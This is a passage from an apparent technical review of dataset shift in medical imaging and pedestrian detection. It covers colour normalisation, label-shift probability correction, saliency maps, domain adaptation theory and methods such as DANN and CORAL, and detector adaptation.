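| No colour correction | 0.702 | 0.726 | 0.506 |
| Equalising the average red, green and blue | 0.696 | 0.715 | 0.507 |
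| Increasing local contrast | 0.712 | 0.689 | 0.559 |
| Subtracting the local average colour | 0.733 | 0.688 | 0.615 |
| LAB reference normalisation | 0.755 | 0.653 | 0.674 |
| Strong colour augmentation | 0.754 | 0.607 | 0.729 |

The two best methods removed about a quarter of the loss in AUROC and hardly changed the results within a dataset. But they missed more cases of glaucoma at these thresholds. A lower threshold could catch some of these cases, but the study did not combine colour correction with recalibration. Methods that translate whole images from one scanner's style to another's might remove differences that simple colour statistics do not capture.

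Cameras may not be the only cause of the remaining loss. The datasets came from different patients, and their glaucoma diagnoses may have followed different rules. The researchers also cropped the ORIGA images themselves, while the ACRIMA and RIM-ONE DL images came already cropped more tightly.

The failure was more extreme on a fourth dataset, G1020, where the mean AUROC was between 0.492 and 0.502 with every colour method, no better than guessing. Networks trained and tested on G1020 itself reached only 0.523, so an unfamiliar camera does not explain the failure. Glaucoma usually enlarges the cup, a hollow in the optic disc, but the ratio of cup to disc height averaged 0.469 in the eyes labelled as glaucoma and 0.461 in the healthy ones. Rahman and colleagues could not determine whether the labels depend on information that is not visible in the disc or whether the cropping and resizing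 removed too much detail.

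## New hospitals: patient mix, labels and decision thresholds

When a model's accuracy falls at a new hospital, the model may be ranking patients worse, its decision threshold may no longer suit the scores it produces, or the hospital's labels may mean something different. A single accuracy figure doesn't separate these causes. *Acute Stroke Classification Using Asymmetric Data Standardization and Orthogonal-Focal Loss* (Uyar, 2026) presents a system that reads CT scans and distinguishes strokes caused by a blockage from strokes caused by bleeding. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct, was 95% within its own dataset and 58% to 62% on scans from other collections. F1 depends on the ranking, the threshold, the prevalence and the labels, so a hospital can learn little from this drop about what to fix.

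### One classifier at three sites

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) measured ranking and thresholds separately. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on NIH chest X-rays. They tested both on 21,834 other NIH images, 720 images from Stanford Hospital in California and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network output a separate yes-or-no decision for up to 12 findings per image, for a total of 303,768 decisions per network. The table gives the mean AUROC over the findings shared by each pair of sites.

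| Network | NIH, eight findings | Stanford, same eight | NIH, ten findings | Hanoi, same ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.857 | 0.824 | 0.829 | 0.893 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.844 | 0.803 | 0.817 | 0.886 |

Ranking was slightly worse at Stanford and better in Hanoi. The thresholds, which the researchers had tuned on NIH images and left unchanged, transferred much less well. For edema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, DenseNet-121's sensitivity fell from 0.424 at NIH to 0.008 at Stanford, where it found one case out of 121. ViT-B/16 found none. Almost all the scores were below the threshold, although the two networks still ranked Stanford's patients reasonably well for edema, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.76.

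Sensitivity for other findings changed by different amounts and in different directions. DenseNet-121's sensitivity for an enlarged heart fell from 0.409 to 0.136 at Stanford, while ViT-B/16's sensitivity for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, rose from 0.495 to 0.700. Lowering every threshold would therefore have helped with some findings and produced more false alarms for others. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, which also applied thresholds from one public dataset to another, mostly found very high sensitivity and very low specificity. A team can't assume in advance that a threshold will be too high or too low.

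### What a flag means at a different prevalence

Even if a model has the same sensitivity and specificity at two hospitals, a patient it flags can be more likely to have the disease at one than at the other. Suppose its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, and each hospital tests 1,000 patients.

| Prevalence | Sick patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
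|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 270 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 79% |
| 3% | 27 of 30 | 97 of 970 | 22% |

The model has the same error rate and AUROC in both rows. But a doctor who learned to trust its flags at the first hospital would be wrong almost four times out of five by trusting them at the second.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proves in general that if the images in each class look the same at both sites, any fixed classifier keeps its sensitivity and specificity, whatever the prevalence. The collapse for edema at Stanford therefore can't come from prevalence alone, although edema was much more common there (17% of images, compared with 2% at NIH). Either the images of patients with edema looked different or the label covered different patients.

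Differences in patient mix and in labelling are both plausible explanations, and the study does not separate them. Among Stanford images with a recorded view, 84% were taken from front to back, compared with 38% at NIH. Hospitals often use this view for patients who are too ill to stand. The NIH labels came from radiology reports, while groups of radiologists labelled the Stanford images.

### Correcting probabilities for label shift

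If only the prevalence has changed, a hospital can correct the model's probabilities without retraining it. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) derives the correction from Bayes' rule, which for each site gives

p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y)

Under label shift, the left side is the same in the source and the target. Setting the two right sides equal and rearranging gives

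pₜ(y | x) = [pₛ(x) / pₜ(x)] × [pₜ(y) / pₛ(y)] × pₛ(y | x)

The first factor is unknown, but it is the same for every class, so it follows from the fact that the probabilities must add up to 1. With only two classes it cancels if one works with odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, use an equivalent form. If the prevalence is πₛ in the source and πₜ in the target,

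new odds = old odds × [πₜ / (1 − πₜ)] / [πₛ / (1 − πₛ)]

Going from 30% to 3% multiplies the odds by about 0.072. A patient with a predicted probability of 50% has odds of 1, which become 0.072, or a probability of about 7%. The same calculation turns the 79% in the table above into 22%.

The correction never changes the order of the patients, but it changes who should be flagged. If missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it is best to flag everyone whose true probability is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. This cut-off applies at any prevalence, as long as the probabilities are right. The equivalent cut-off on the model's original output, however, is 10% at the first hospital and about 61% at the second.

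The hospital also needs to know its own prevalence. It could use medical records, or it could follow Lipton and colleagues and estimate the prevalence from the share of unlabelled patients the model flags. For two classes, their method reduces to

πₜ = (share flagged − 1 + specificity) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the model flags 124 of 1,000 patients at the second hospital, which gives (0.124 − 0.1)/0.8 = 3%. The method works even with an inaccurate model, as long as the model does better than chance, because at chance the denominator is zero.

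Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested a related correction on 30 medical image tasks. They trained a network for each task and changed the class proportions in the task's test set until one class was up to ten times as common as another. Recalibrating with the new proportions lowered the average penalty for errors by 25% compared with using the original scores. It still worked when the estimated proportions were slightly wrong. But they created the shift by resampling images from the same dataset, so they measured the 25% reduction under the correction's main assumption, that the look of each class does not change.

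### When the correction fails

The correction goes wrong if the images within a class have changed. Suppose the second hospital also has a new scanner, which lowers the model's specificity from 0.9 to 0.85. The model now flags 17% of patients, and the formula estimates a prevalence of 9%, three times the true figure. The corrected probabilities will be too high. A change in patients can also alter the images, even on an identical scanner, because the disease looks different if a specialist hospital receives more advanced cases. And if the training data had no examples of a disease, no correction can produce a probability for it.

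Roschewitz and colleagues check the assumption that only prevalence has changed by resampling the old images to match the estimated new prevalence, then comparing them with the new images. If the two sets still differ, something else has changed, but even a good match cannot fully rule out covariate shift. The comparison has to use features of the images. In a test with 250 mammography exams, comparing features from trained networks detected at least 80% of scanner changes, while comparing only the model's outputs detected 25%.

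The model's original probabilities also have to be correct for the source, and engineers often distort them on purpose. Chapagai and colleagues gave each positive edema image eight times the weight of a negative one to stop the network from ignoring a rare finding. Its scores should therefore behave roughly as if 15% of patients had edema, though only 2% of the NIH images showed it. The formula would multiply the odds at Stanford by about 9 if πₛ were set to 2%, but by about 1.1 if it were set to 15%.

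When these conditions are in doubt, a hospital can label some of its own cases and reset the threshold, as in the glaucoma study. Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) did this in *TRUST* with a model meant to pick out mammograms that no radiologist needs to read. They trained it on American and Australian images, then used a fifth of the cases from a Canadian screening programme to choose a threshold that would keep at least 95% of cancers for radiologists to read. At that threshold, the model dismissed 20% of the remaining 4,797 cases. The reported figures imply that these included five of the 119 cancers. The sample used to choose the threshold contained only 30 cancers, so a different sample could have given a noticeably different threshold.

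### Labels from reports and labels from experts

Changing the decision threshold cannot fix a disagreement about the labels. Large chest X-ray datasets usually get their labels from software that searches radiologists' reports for names of diseases. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* gives an example in which the radiologist reported no sign of pneumonia, but the software labelled the image as pneumonia.

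Errors like this lower a model's measured AUROC even when its ranking is good. Suppose a share a of the images labelled positive are really negative, a share b of those labelled negative are really positive, and the errors are otherwise random. Then

measured AUROC = ½ + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − ½)

If DenseNet-121's true AUROC were 0.893 at both NIH and Hanoi, label errors with a + b of about 0.16 at NIH would be enough to lower the measured score there to 0.829. Five radiologists labelled each Hanoi image, and Chapagai and colleagues think these cleaner labels help explain the higher score. It also fits this explanation that 43% of DenseNet-121's flags were correct in Hanoi, compared with 36% at NIH, even though the findings were slightly rarer in Hanoi. Some of the "false alarms" at NIH were probably real findings that the labels had missed. But all the Hanoi images also used the same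 standard view, which may have made them easier to read.

*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing both kinds of label on the same patients. Two radiologists in Cambridge labelled 650 X-rays without seeing the reports, and separately labelled the 650 reports without seeing the images. A senior radiologist settled disagreements about the images. Of the 794 findings they marked as present on the images, 59% were negative according to the reports. Of the 618 findings present in the reports, 40% were negative on the images.

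This disagreement changed the models' scores. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, the average AUROC was 0.77 against the image labels and 0.71 against the report labels. For lung opacity, a broader term for any unusually dense area, it was 0.77 against the image labels and 0.73 to 0.74 against the report labels. Although the patients, images and models were the same, the gap for consolidation is about as large as DenseNet-121's gain between NIH and Hanoi.

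Label choice can also change which model looks best. Fytas and colleagues ranked vision-language models, all further trained on Cambridge data, by how well they detected atelectasis. The ranking based on image labels was almost unrelated to the ranking based on reports.

Report labels are a better standard for predicting a doctor's final conclusion, and image labels are better for finding what is visible. A radiologist writing a report often knows the patient's history, which can help distinguish an infection from other causes of a dense area. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that a report may also draw on blood tests that matter more than anything in the image. The Cambridge radiologists agreed with each other far more often about the reports than about the images. Stanford's expert labels are uncertain as well. According to *The Illusion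 of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), five radiologists read 500 of Stanford's test cases, and all five saw atelectasis in only 32.

Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, attributed poor transfer between X-ray datasets to a shift in the labels, not the images. That seems too strong as a general rule, given how much a new scanner alone changed the results in the retinal study by De Fauw and colleagues. Labels do not easily explain the worst X-ray results either. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, seven networks trained on NIH images had AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.54 on Stanford images. For labels to lower the 0.82 that Chapagai and colleagues measured to 0.5, a + b would have to be close to 1, which would make the labels almost useless. Differences in how the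 two teams prepared the images and trained the networks more likely explain the gap.

If two hospitals define a disease differently, Castro and colleagues see no general mathematical solution. Someone may have to relabel at least part of the data under the new definition.

### Saliency maps and model confidence

Labelling takes time, so a hospital might hope to spot errors from the model's saliency maps, or heat maps. A doctor might distrust a flag if the map highlights the wrong place. Chapagai and colleagues tested this idea on their two networks. Across 520 findings at Stanford, the brightest point of DenseNet-121's map fell inside the radiologists' outline 57.5% of the time. When other radiologists marked the most representative point, it fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

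A map can miss the exact spot and still help if maps for wrong flags look different from maps for correct ones. The researchers measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest by dividing the share of the colour inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest fills. They compared this measure with the model's confidence, defined as the distance between a score and its threshold. They also built a detector that combined confidence with a second sign of doubt, how much the prediction changed when they mirrored the image, and then added the map measure to it. The table gives each method's AUROC for separating DenseNet-121's correct flags from its wrong ones.

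| Method | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Saliency map | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Confidence and mirroring | 0.646 | 0.625 | 0.669 |
| Confidence, mirroring and saliency map | 0.648 | 0.616 | 0.646 |

Adding the map gave almost no benefit at NIH and made the detector worse in Hanoi. At NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong after adjusting for confidence, so the detector learned to rate them as more likely to be wrong, but in Hanoi they were more likely to be right. For both networks and all three sites, the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011. Refitting the detector with local labels did not help it detect wrong flags either, though it helped somewhat with missed findings.

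The way DenseNet-121 computes its score helps explain this. If M(u, v) is the value of the full map at each position, H and W are the map's height and width, z is the raw score and b is a constant, then

sum of all M(u, v) = H × W × (z − b)

The map shows where the evidence for the score lies, but it does not independently check whether the score is correct. Confident false alarms, like correct flags, are based on strong evidence that usually lies in the chest. The study tested only one way of summarising the maps and involved no doctors, so a radiologist might still notice something useful in an individual map.

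Confidence was a modestly useful guide to which flags were correct, and a better one than map concentration. Keeping only the more confident half of DenseNet-121's flags in Hanoi reduced the share that were false alarms from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50%. Either policy also discards some correct flags.

### Use in clinics

Tests on stored images leave out much of what happens in a clinic. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied Google's retinal screening system at 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses photographed patients' eyes, often in rooms they could not darken properly. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Slow internet connections also delayed results and held up the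 queue. An AUROC calculated only on gradable images would have missed these problems, because it leaves out patients whose images the system rejects.

Later trials show that AI can work well in routine screening. Shafie and colleagues report that in MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden, using AI to decide how radiologists read each mammogram cut their reading workload by 44% while maintaining the cancer detection rate. Follow-up analyses found that the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, was no worse than with standard reading by two radiologists, within the trial's margin. The trial is stronger evidence than any test on stored images because it measured what happened to patients when radiologists used the system. But Shafie and colleagues note that such results apply to a particular population, workflow and threshold.

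## Aligning training images with deployment images

A hospital or car maker can often collect many images from a new site long before anyone labels them. Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) trains a model on labelled source images together with these unlabelled target images. Because the target images have no labels, every method has to assume something about how labels in the two domains are related. Some of the methods below change how much each source image counts or which features a network computes. Others translate images between the domains or train on the model's own predictions.

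### Weighting the source images

Under covariate shift, a given image has the same correct label in both domains. Engineers can then estimate the average loss in the target from source images, by counting each image in proportion to how much more common it is in the target:

average target loss = average over source images of w(x) × ℓ(f(x), y), with w(x) = pₜ(x) / pₛ(x)

This follows from writing the target average as a sum of pₜ(x) × loss, then multiplying and dividing each term by pₛ(x). The ratio w(x) = pₜ(x)/pₛ(x) is called an importance weight.

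The earlier detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 30% at night. If 5% of pedestrians in the source and 50% in the target appear at night, each night example gets a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10 and each day example a weight of 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53. The weighted miss rate is 0.05 × 10 × 30% + 0.95 × 0.53 × 2% ≈ 16%, which is correct for the target city and requires no labelled images from it. Training with the same weights gives night scenes more influence on the model. Under label shift, the weight is instead the class ratio pₜ(y)/pₛ(y).

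Weighting makes the estimate noisier. A common measure of the effective number of examples is (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). For 10,000 source pedestrians, 500 of them at night, this gives about 1,900.

Nobody knows pₛ(x) or pₜ(x) for real images, but a classifier trained to tell the two domains apart can estimate their ratio. If it trains on equal numbers of source and target images, w(x) is its probability for "target" divided by its probability for "source". This works poorly when the domains are easy to tell apart. If a new scanner printed a faint, harmless mark on every image, the weights of nearly all source images would fall towards zero.

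Weighting fails where the source has no examples. If the training images contain no jaywalkers, pₛ(x) is zero for images of jaywalkers and the ratio is undefined. Reweighting pictures of people on the sidewalk cannot replace the missing images, and the weighted error estimate leaves jaywalkers out. If the source contains a single jaywalker frame and jaywalkers are ten times as common in the target, the frame counts ten times, but it still shows one person in one pose. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019) calls weighting useless when the domains do not overlap, as when a model moves from products on white backgrounds to photographs in natural settings, almost the same change that Saenko's coffee-cup robot faced.

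Even where the domains overlap, weighting does not always help. Castro and colleagues note that if only the mix of patients differs, a model that has learned the right answer for every kind of patient needs no weights. Weights matter mainly for a model too simple to fit all patients well, because they determine which patients it fits best.

### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked how badly a classifier trained on the source could do in the target. For yes-or-no classification, they proved that any classifier h in a chosen family satisfies

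target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

plus a sampling term that shrinks as the number of unlabelled images grows.

Held-out source images are enough to measure the source error. Two classifiers in the family may disagree on a larger share of images in one domain than in the other, and the divergence, d, is twice the largest such difference for any pair. The joint error, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that a single classifier in the family can achieve.

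To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. If h is wrong about a target image, then either h* is also wrong or the two disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus their disagreement rate on target images. That rate is at most ½d higher than their disagreement rate on source images. They can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on source images is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. With a source error of 5%, a ½d of 10% and a λ of 3%, the target error is at most 18%.

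Unlabelled images are enough to estimate the divergence. Ben-David and colleagues train a domain classifier to separate source from target images and then compute

½d ≈ 1 − (share of source images misclassified + share of target images misclassified)

A domain classifier that misclassifies 10% of the images from each domain gives 0.8, and one that does no better than guessing gives 0. For the bound, the domain classifier must be flexible enough to represent the places where two classifiers in the family disagree.

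The bound is often too loose to be useful. The network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise hospital systems was almost always right, which would make ½d close to 1. The bound would then allow almost any target error. Yet their pneumonia network trained at NIH did only moderately worse at Mount Sinai. The bound is loose because it has to cover the worst classifiers in the family, including one that diagnoses pneumonia from the metal token in the corner of the X-ray.

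Measuring λ requires target labels. If two clinics receive identical sets of photographs, 8% of which show grade 1 retinopathy, but only one clinic refers patients with grade 1, any classifier will misclassify each of those photographs at one of the clinics. λ is therefore at least 8%. The unlabelled photographs would look exactly the same if the clinics followed the same rule and λ were zero.

Engineers who use the bound to design a method usually assume that λ is small and try to reduce the source error and the divergence.

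### Making the features match

A network can reduce the divergence by computing features that look alike in both domains. Its encoder turns each image into features, and a classifier predicts the label from them. Wu and colleagues describe the loss that many such methods share, which is essentially

loss = source error + c × D(source features, target features)

D is zero when the two sets of features have the same distribution and positive otherwise, and c sets how much weight D gets. Only the source error uses labels, which come from the source data.

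The simplest choice for D is the distance between the average source feature and the average target feature. But suppose a feature has the values 1 and 3 in the source and 0 and 4 in the target. Both averages are 2, so this distance is zero although the features differ. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such differences by comparing individual images with a similarity function k, which is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

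MMD² = average k(s, s′) + average k(t, t′) − 2 × average k(s, t)

Here s and s′ are the features of source images, and t and t′ are those of target images. The terms cancel if source images resemble target images as much as images within each domain resemble one another. If k is bell-shaped, as is common, MMD is zero only when the source and target features have identical distributions.

Correlation alignment (CORAL) matches covariances, which record how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The version for neural networks uses

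D = ‖Cₛ − Cₜ‖² / (4m²)

where Cₛ and Cₜ are the covariance matrices, m is the number of features and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. In the example above, the variance is 1 in the source and 4 in the target, so CORAL would detect the difference that the averages missed. It resembles the colour correction that worked best for glaucoma, but CORAL works on learned features and also matches the correlations between them.

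A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) learns its measure of difference during training. It adds a domain classifier to the encoder and the label classifier, and each round of training has five steps:

1. The encoder computes features for a batch of labelled source images and a batch of unlabelled target images.
2. The label classifier predicts labels for the source images, which gives a label loss.
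3. The domain classifier predicts which domain each image came from, which gives a domain loss.
4. The training program adjusts the label classifier to lower the label loss and the domain classifier to lower the domain loss.
5. It adjusts the encoder to lower the label loss and raise the domain loss.

The last step uses gradient reversal. A gradient gives the direction in which changing the weights raises a loss fastest, and training normally moves the weights the opposite way. For the encoder, gradient reversal flips the sign of the domain loss's gradient, so the weights move to make the domains harder to tell apart. If a metal token reveals the hospital, the domain classifier learns to use it, and further training weakens the features that encode it. Engineers discard the domain classifier after training.

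When the domain classifier does no better than guessing, the features may match, or the classifier may be too weak to find the remaining difference.

### How perfect alignment can do harm

Suppose half the patients in the source have a disease but only a tenth of those in the target do. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses them must flag the same share of patients in each.

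| Share flagged in both domains | Lowest possible source error | Lowest possible target error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 40% |
| 30% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 40% | 0% |

A classifier that flags a share q of patients when a share π are sick must be wrong about at least |q − π| of them. Perfect alignment makes q the same in both domains, so if the prevalences are 0.5 and 0.1, the source and target errors sum to at least |q − 0.5| + |q − 0.1|, which is never below 0.4. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves the general rule that the two errors sum to at least the difference in prevalence. It states the rule for groups of people, but the same proof works for domains. An earlier paper, *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019), proves a bound specifically for domain adaptation. That bound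 also covers imperfect alignment but is much looser, and gives only about 0.07 in this example.

A model without any alignment could do much better. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 in both domains, its error would be 0.1 in each, for a total of 0.2. It would flag 50% of source patients and 18% of target patients. This gap correctly reflects the difference in prevalence, but alignment training tends to remove it because a domain classifier can use it to distinguish the domains.

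Alignment can fail even when positives are equally common in both domains. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which each image is a single number. Source images are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and are positive above −0.5. Target images are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and are positive below 1.5. A classifier that labels everything between −0.5 and 1.5 as positive is right on every image in both domains. If an encoder adds 1 to every source image and subtracts 1 from every target image, both domains spread evenly between 0 and 1 and match perfectly. But the positives are now in the upper half in the source and in the lower half in the target. Any classifier applied to the encoded values is wrong about each value in exactly one domain, so its error rates in the two domains sum to 1, and a classifier with no source errors is wrong about every target image.

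This is consistent with the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, because the encoder reduced the divergence to zero but raised λ from 0 to 1. Without target labels, an engineer could measure the drop in divergence but not the rise in λ.

Zhao and colleagues also trained DANNs to transfer between collections of digit images that contain the digits in different proportions. In all four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly within ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training images kept rising. The decline fits their theory, although these experiments do not separate the effect of the different digit proportions from that of other differences between the collections.

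In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) varied the class shares directly by resampling the target data, creating 560 pairs of source and target with different gaps in class shares. They tested 13 adaptation methods on these pairs, which came from 14 datasets of images, text and tables, including tissue images from different hospitals. The methods often beat training on the source alone when the shares had not been changed, but many did worse than that baseline when the shares differed severely. The methods that did worse included feature alignment, self-training and methods that adjust an already trained model.

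Two corrections removed much of the harm. During training, Garg and colleagues sampled source images equally from each class and target images equally from each predicted class. After training, they estimated the target's class shares and adjusted the model's probabilities to match, much like the prevalence correction for a new hospital. Accuracy often rose by 2 to 10 percentage points when the source and target shares differed greatly, and changed by less than half a point when they matched. Both corrections depend on the model's predictions, so they can fail if the model confuses the classes badly in the target.

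Wu and colleagues instead relax the alignment. They require only that target features fall where source features are already reasonably common, so that pₜ(z)/pₛ(z) stays below a limit for every feature value z. If disease prevalence is 50% in the source and 10% in the target, healthy patients make up 50% of the source and 90% of the target, so a limit of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 allows a classifier to be right in both domains. The condition still allows the encoder to place healthy target patients among sick source patients. They can rule that out only with further assumptions, such as that similar images get similar features and that the classes are well separated.

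Alignment can also discard useful information. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues that matching the features exactly is too strict when the domains partly overlap, and gives examples where training on the source alone does better. If a hospital treats many children and the source data includes few, removing age information would make the domains more alike, but a doctor may need the patient's age to interpret the image.

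### What unlabelled images cannot settle

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that a better algorithm cannot remove the need for assumptions. They used pairs of problems that no method can tell apart without target labels.

In one such pair, each image is again a number, this time between 0 and 1, and a classifier labels everything below some cut-off as positive. Source images are spread evenly over the range, and all are positive except those between 0.7 and 0.9. The best cut-off is 0.7, which gives a source error of 10%. All the target images lie between 0.9 and 1, so importance weighting counts only the source images in that range, which are positive, and moves the cut-off to 1. The two cases have the same unlabelled target images but opposite target labels. Weighting lowers the target error from 100% to 0% if the target images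 are positive, and raises it from 0% to 100% if they are negative.

The case with negative target images violates the covariate shift assumption because the same number has different labels in the two domains. The assumption holds if source and target images instead alternate within the range and never share an exact value, but only because no image then occurs in both domains. Real photographs are similar, since two of them almost never match pixel for pixel.

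Ben-David, Luu and colleagues used constructions like this to prove that covariate shift combined with either a small divergence or a small λ does not guarantee success. For each combination, any method has at least a 50% chance, on some problem, of producing a classifier that is wrong on half or more of the target. A small divergence and a small λ together are enough, but measuring λ requires target labels. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* similarly concludes that guarantees under covariate shift require either strong prior knowledge about the task or impractically large training samples.

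These worst-case results mean that good performance at one hospital and similar-looking features at the next do not guarantee good performance there. Adaptation may still usually work, because new scanners are not designed to defeat a particular model.

Even a few labelled target images help. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training that minimises α × target error + (1 − α) × source error. This weighted error differs from the true target error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). If ½d is 10% and λ is 3%, setting α to 0.8 limits the difference to 2.6 percentage points. But a high α makes training rely heavily on the few labelled target images, so the best α depends on how many there are and how much the domains differ.

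### Assumptions about causes

Knowing how the images and labels came about can justify an assumption that the unlabelled images cannot confirm. Castro and colleagues ask whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. A biopsy result would not change, because the disease causes both the result and the lesion's appearance. A radiologist's outline of a tumour would change, because the radiologist draws it from the image. They call predicting the biopsy result anticausal and predicting the outline causal.

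The causal direction between image and label suggests which parts of the joint distribution can change separately. If disease causes the image, prevalence can change while the look of each disease stays the same, which is label shift. If the image causes the label, the mix of patients can change while the labelling rule stays the same, which is covariate shift. The table adapts their list of shifts and remedies.

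| What differs at the new site | Direction | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of patients | Image causes label | Importance weights, if the source covers the new patients |
| Prevalence | Disease causes image | Class weights or corrected probabilities |
| How the disease affects the body | Disease causes image | None without strong assumptions |
| Labelling rule | Image causes label | Relabelling |
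| Scanner or protocol | Either | Image normalisation or feature alignment |

Feature alignment is easiest to justify for a new scanner when the patients and prevalence stay the same, because the feature distributions should then match. If prevalence also differs, matching features within each class makes more sense, so that sick patients have similar features in both domains, as do healthy patients. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) builds on this assumption. The sum of errors then no longer has to reach 0.4, because the classifier can flag a different share of patients in each domain. But without target labels, a method has to infer the classes, and if it infers them wrongly, it can match sick patients with healthy ones.

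How a hospital selects its data can also matter. Suppose it keeps a scan only if the image looks abnormal or a laboratory test is positive. Every normal-looking scan in the collection then has a positive test, which would not be true among all its patients. Castro and colleagues warn that selection that depends on both image and label can create such false associations, and correcting them requires knowing how the selection worked.

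Many newer methods aim to learn causal features directly. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed more than 82 studies and concluded that researchers have largely not verified whether deep networks recover causes or just stable correlations. Most of the evaluations measure accuracy, which cannot distinguish the two. A sign of treatment, such as a chest drain, would look as stable as the disease if it appeared at every hospital in a study.

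### Adapting detectors

A change in the images can affect a pedestrian detector at several stages. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026), in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a survey of detection across domains, write the process as

p(detections | image) = sum over proposals b of p(detections | b, image) × p(b | image)

where b is a set of candidate regions. Suppose the proposals cover 95% of pedestrians in the source and the classifier accepts 90% of those, so the detector finds 85.5%. In a new city, the proposals cover only 80% and the classifier accepts 80% of those, so the detector finds 64%. Restoring the classifier to 90% would raise this to 72%, and even a perfect classifier could not exceed 80%. Detectors without a separate proposal stage have a similar limit, because they start from anchors or learned guesses about where objects may be.

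The stages also affect one another during adaptation. Changing the encoder to align its features also changes the proposals that the classifier receives. The classifier and the part that adjusts the boxes use the same features, so a change to the encoder that helps the detector recognise pedestrians may make it less accurate at locating them.

Most of a street image is road, buildings and sky, so a domain classifier trained on whole images may mostly compare backgrounds, and the encoder may lose details that separate a person from a pole. Aligning the features of individual proposals puts more weight on people but leaves out any pedestrian without a proposal. The prevalence problem can also return. If half the source proposals show pedestrians and only a tenth of the target proposals do, matching their features exactly again forces the source and target error rates to sum to at least 0.4.

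Confidence scores can become unreliable even if the features match. A detector is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of its detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. In a new domain, it may give high scores to shadows and low scores to real people, so a threshold chosen on source images no longer gives the expected balance of misses and false alarms. Self-training also suffers because it often uses these scores to choose which predictions to learn from.

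According to Deshmukh and colleagues, the bound of Ben-David and colleagues does not apply directly to detectors. The bound counts one error per image, while average precision depends on how all the detections rank against one another. It also assumes a fixed distribution of inputs, but a detector's own proposals determine what its later stages receive.

The survey classified about 60 methods and found that almost none explicitly addressed proposal coverage or calibration. It also argues that most alignment methods improve classification but make box positions less accurate. This is plausible, but most papers report only mean average precision, which combines the two, so the survey cannot show how common the trade-off is. Deshmukh and colleagues recommend measuring the stages separately: how many objects the proposals cover, how accurate the classifier is on correct boxes, how far the detected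 boxes are from the true ones, and how well the scores match the share of correct detections.

*Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* reports a baseline without adaptation. The researchers trained a separate Faster R-CNN detector on each dataset and scored it only on categories that the training and test datasets shared. The table gives mean average precision for the two driving datasets.

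| Trained on | Tested on Cityscapes | Tested on BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 40.2% | 2.5% |
| BDD100K | 27.5% | 29.8% |

Replacing each predicted label with the most similar name in the test dataset raised precision only from 2.5% to 4.0% in one direction and from 27.5% to 28.7% in the other. Differences in category names therefore explain little of the loss, but the study did not measure proposals separately, so it is unclear which stage failed.

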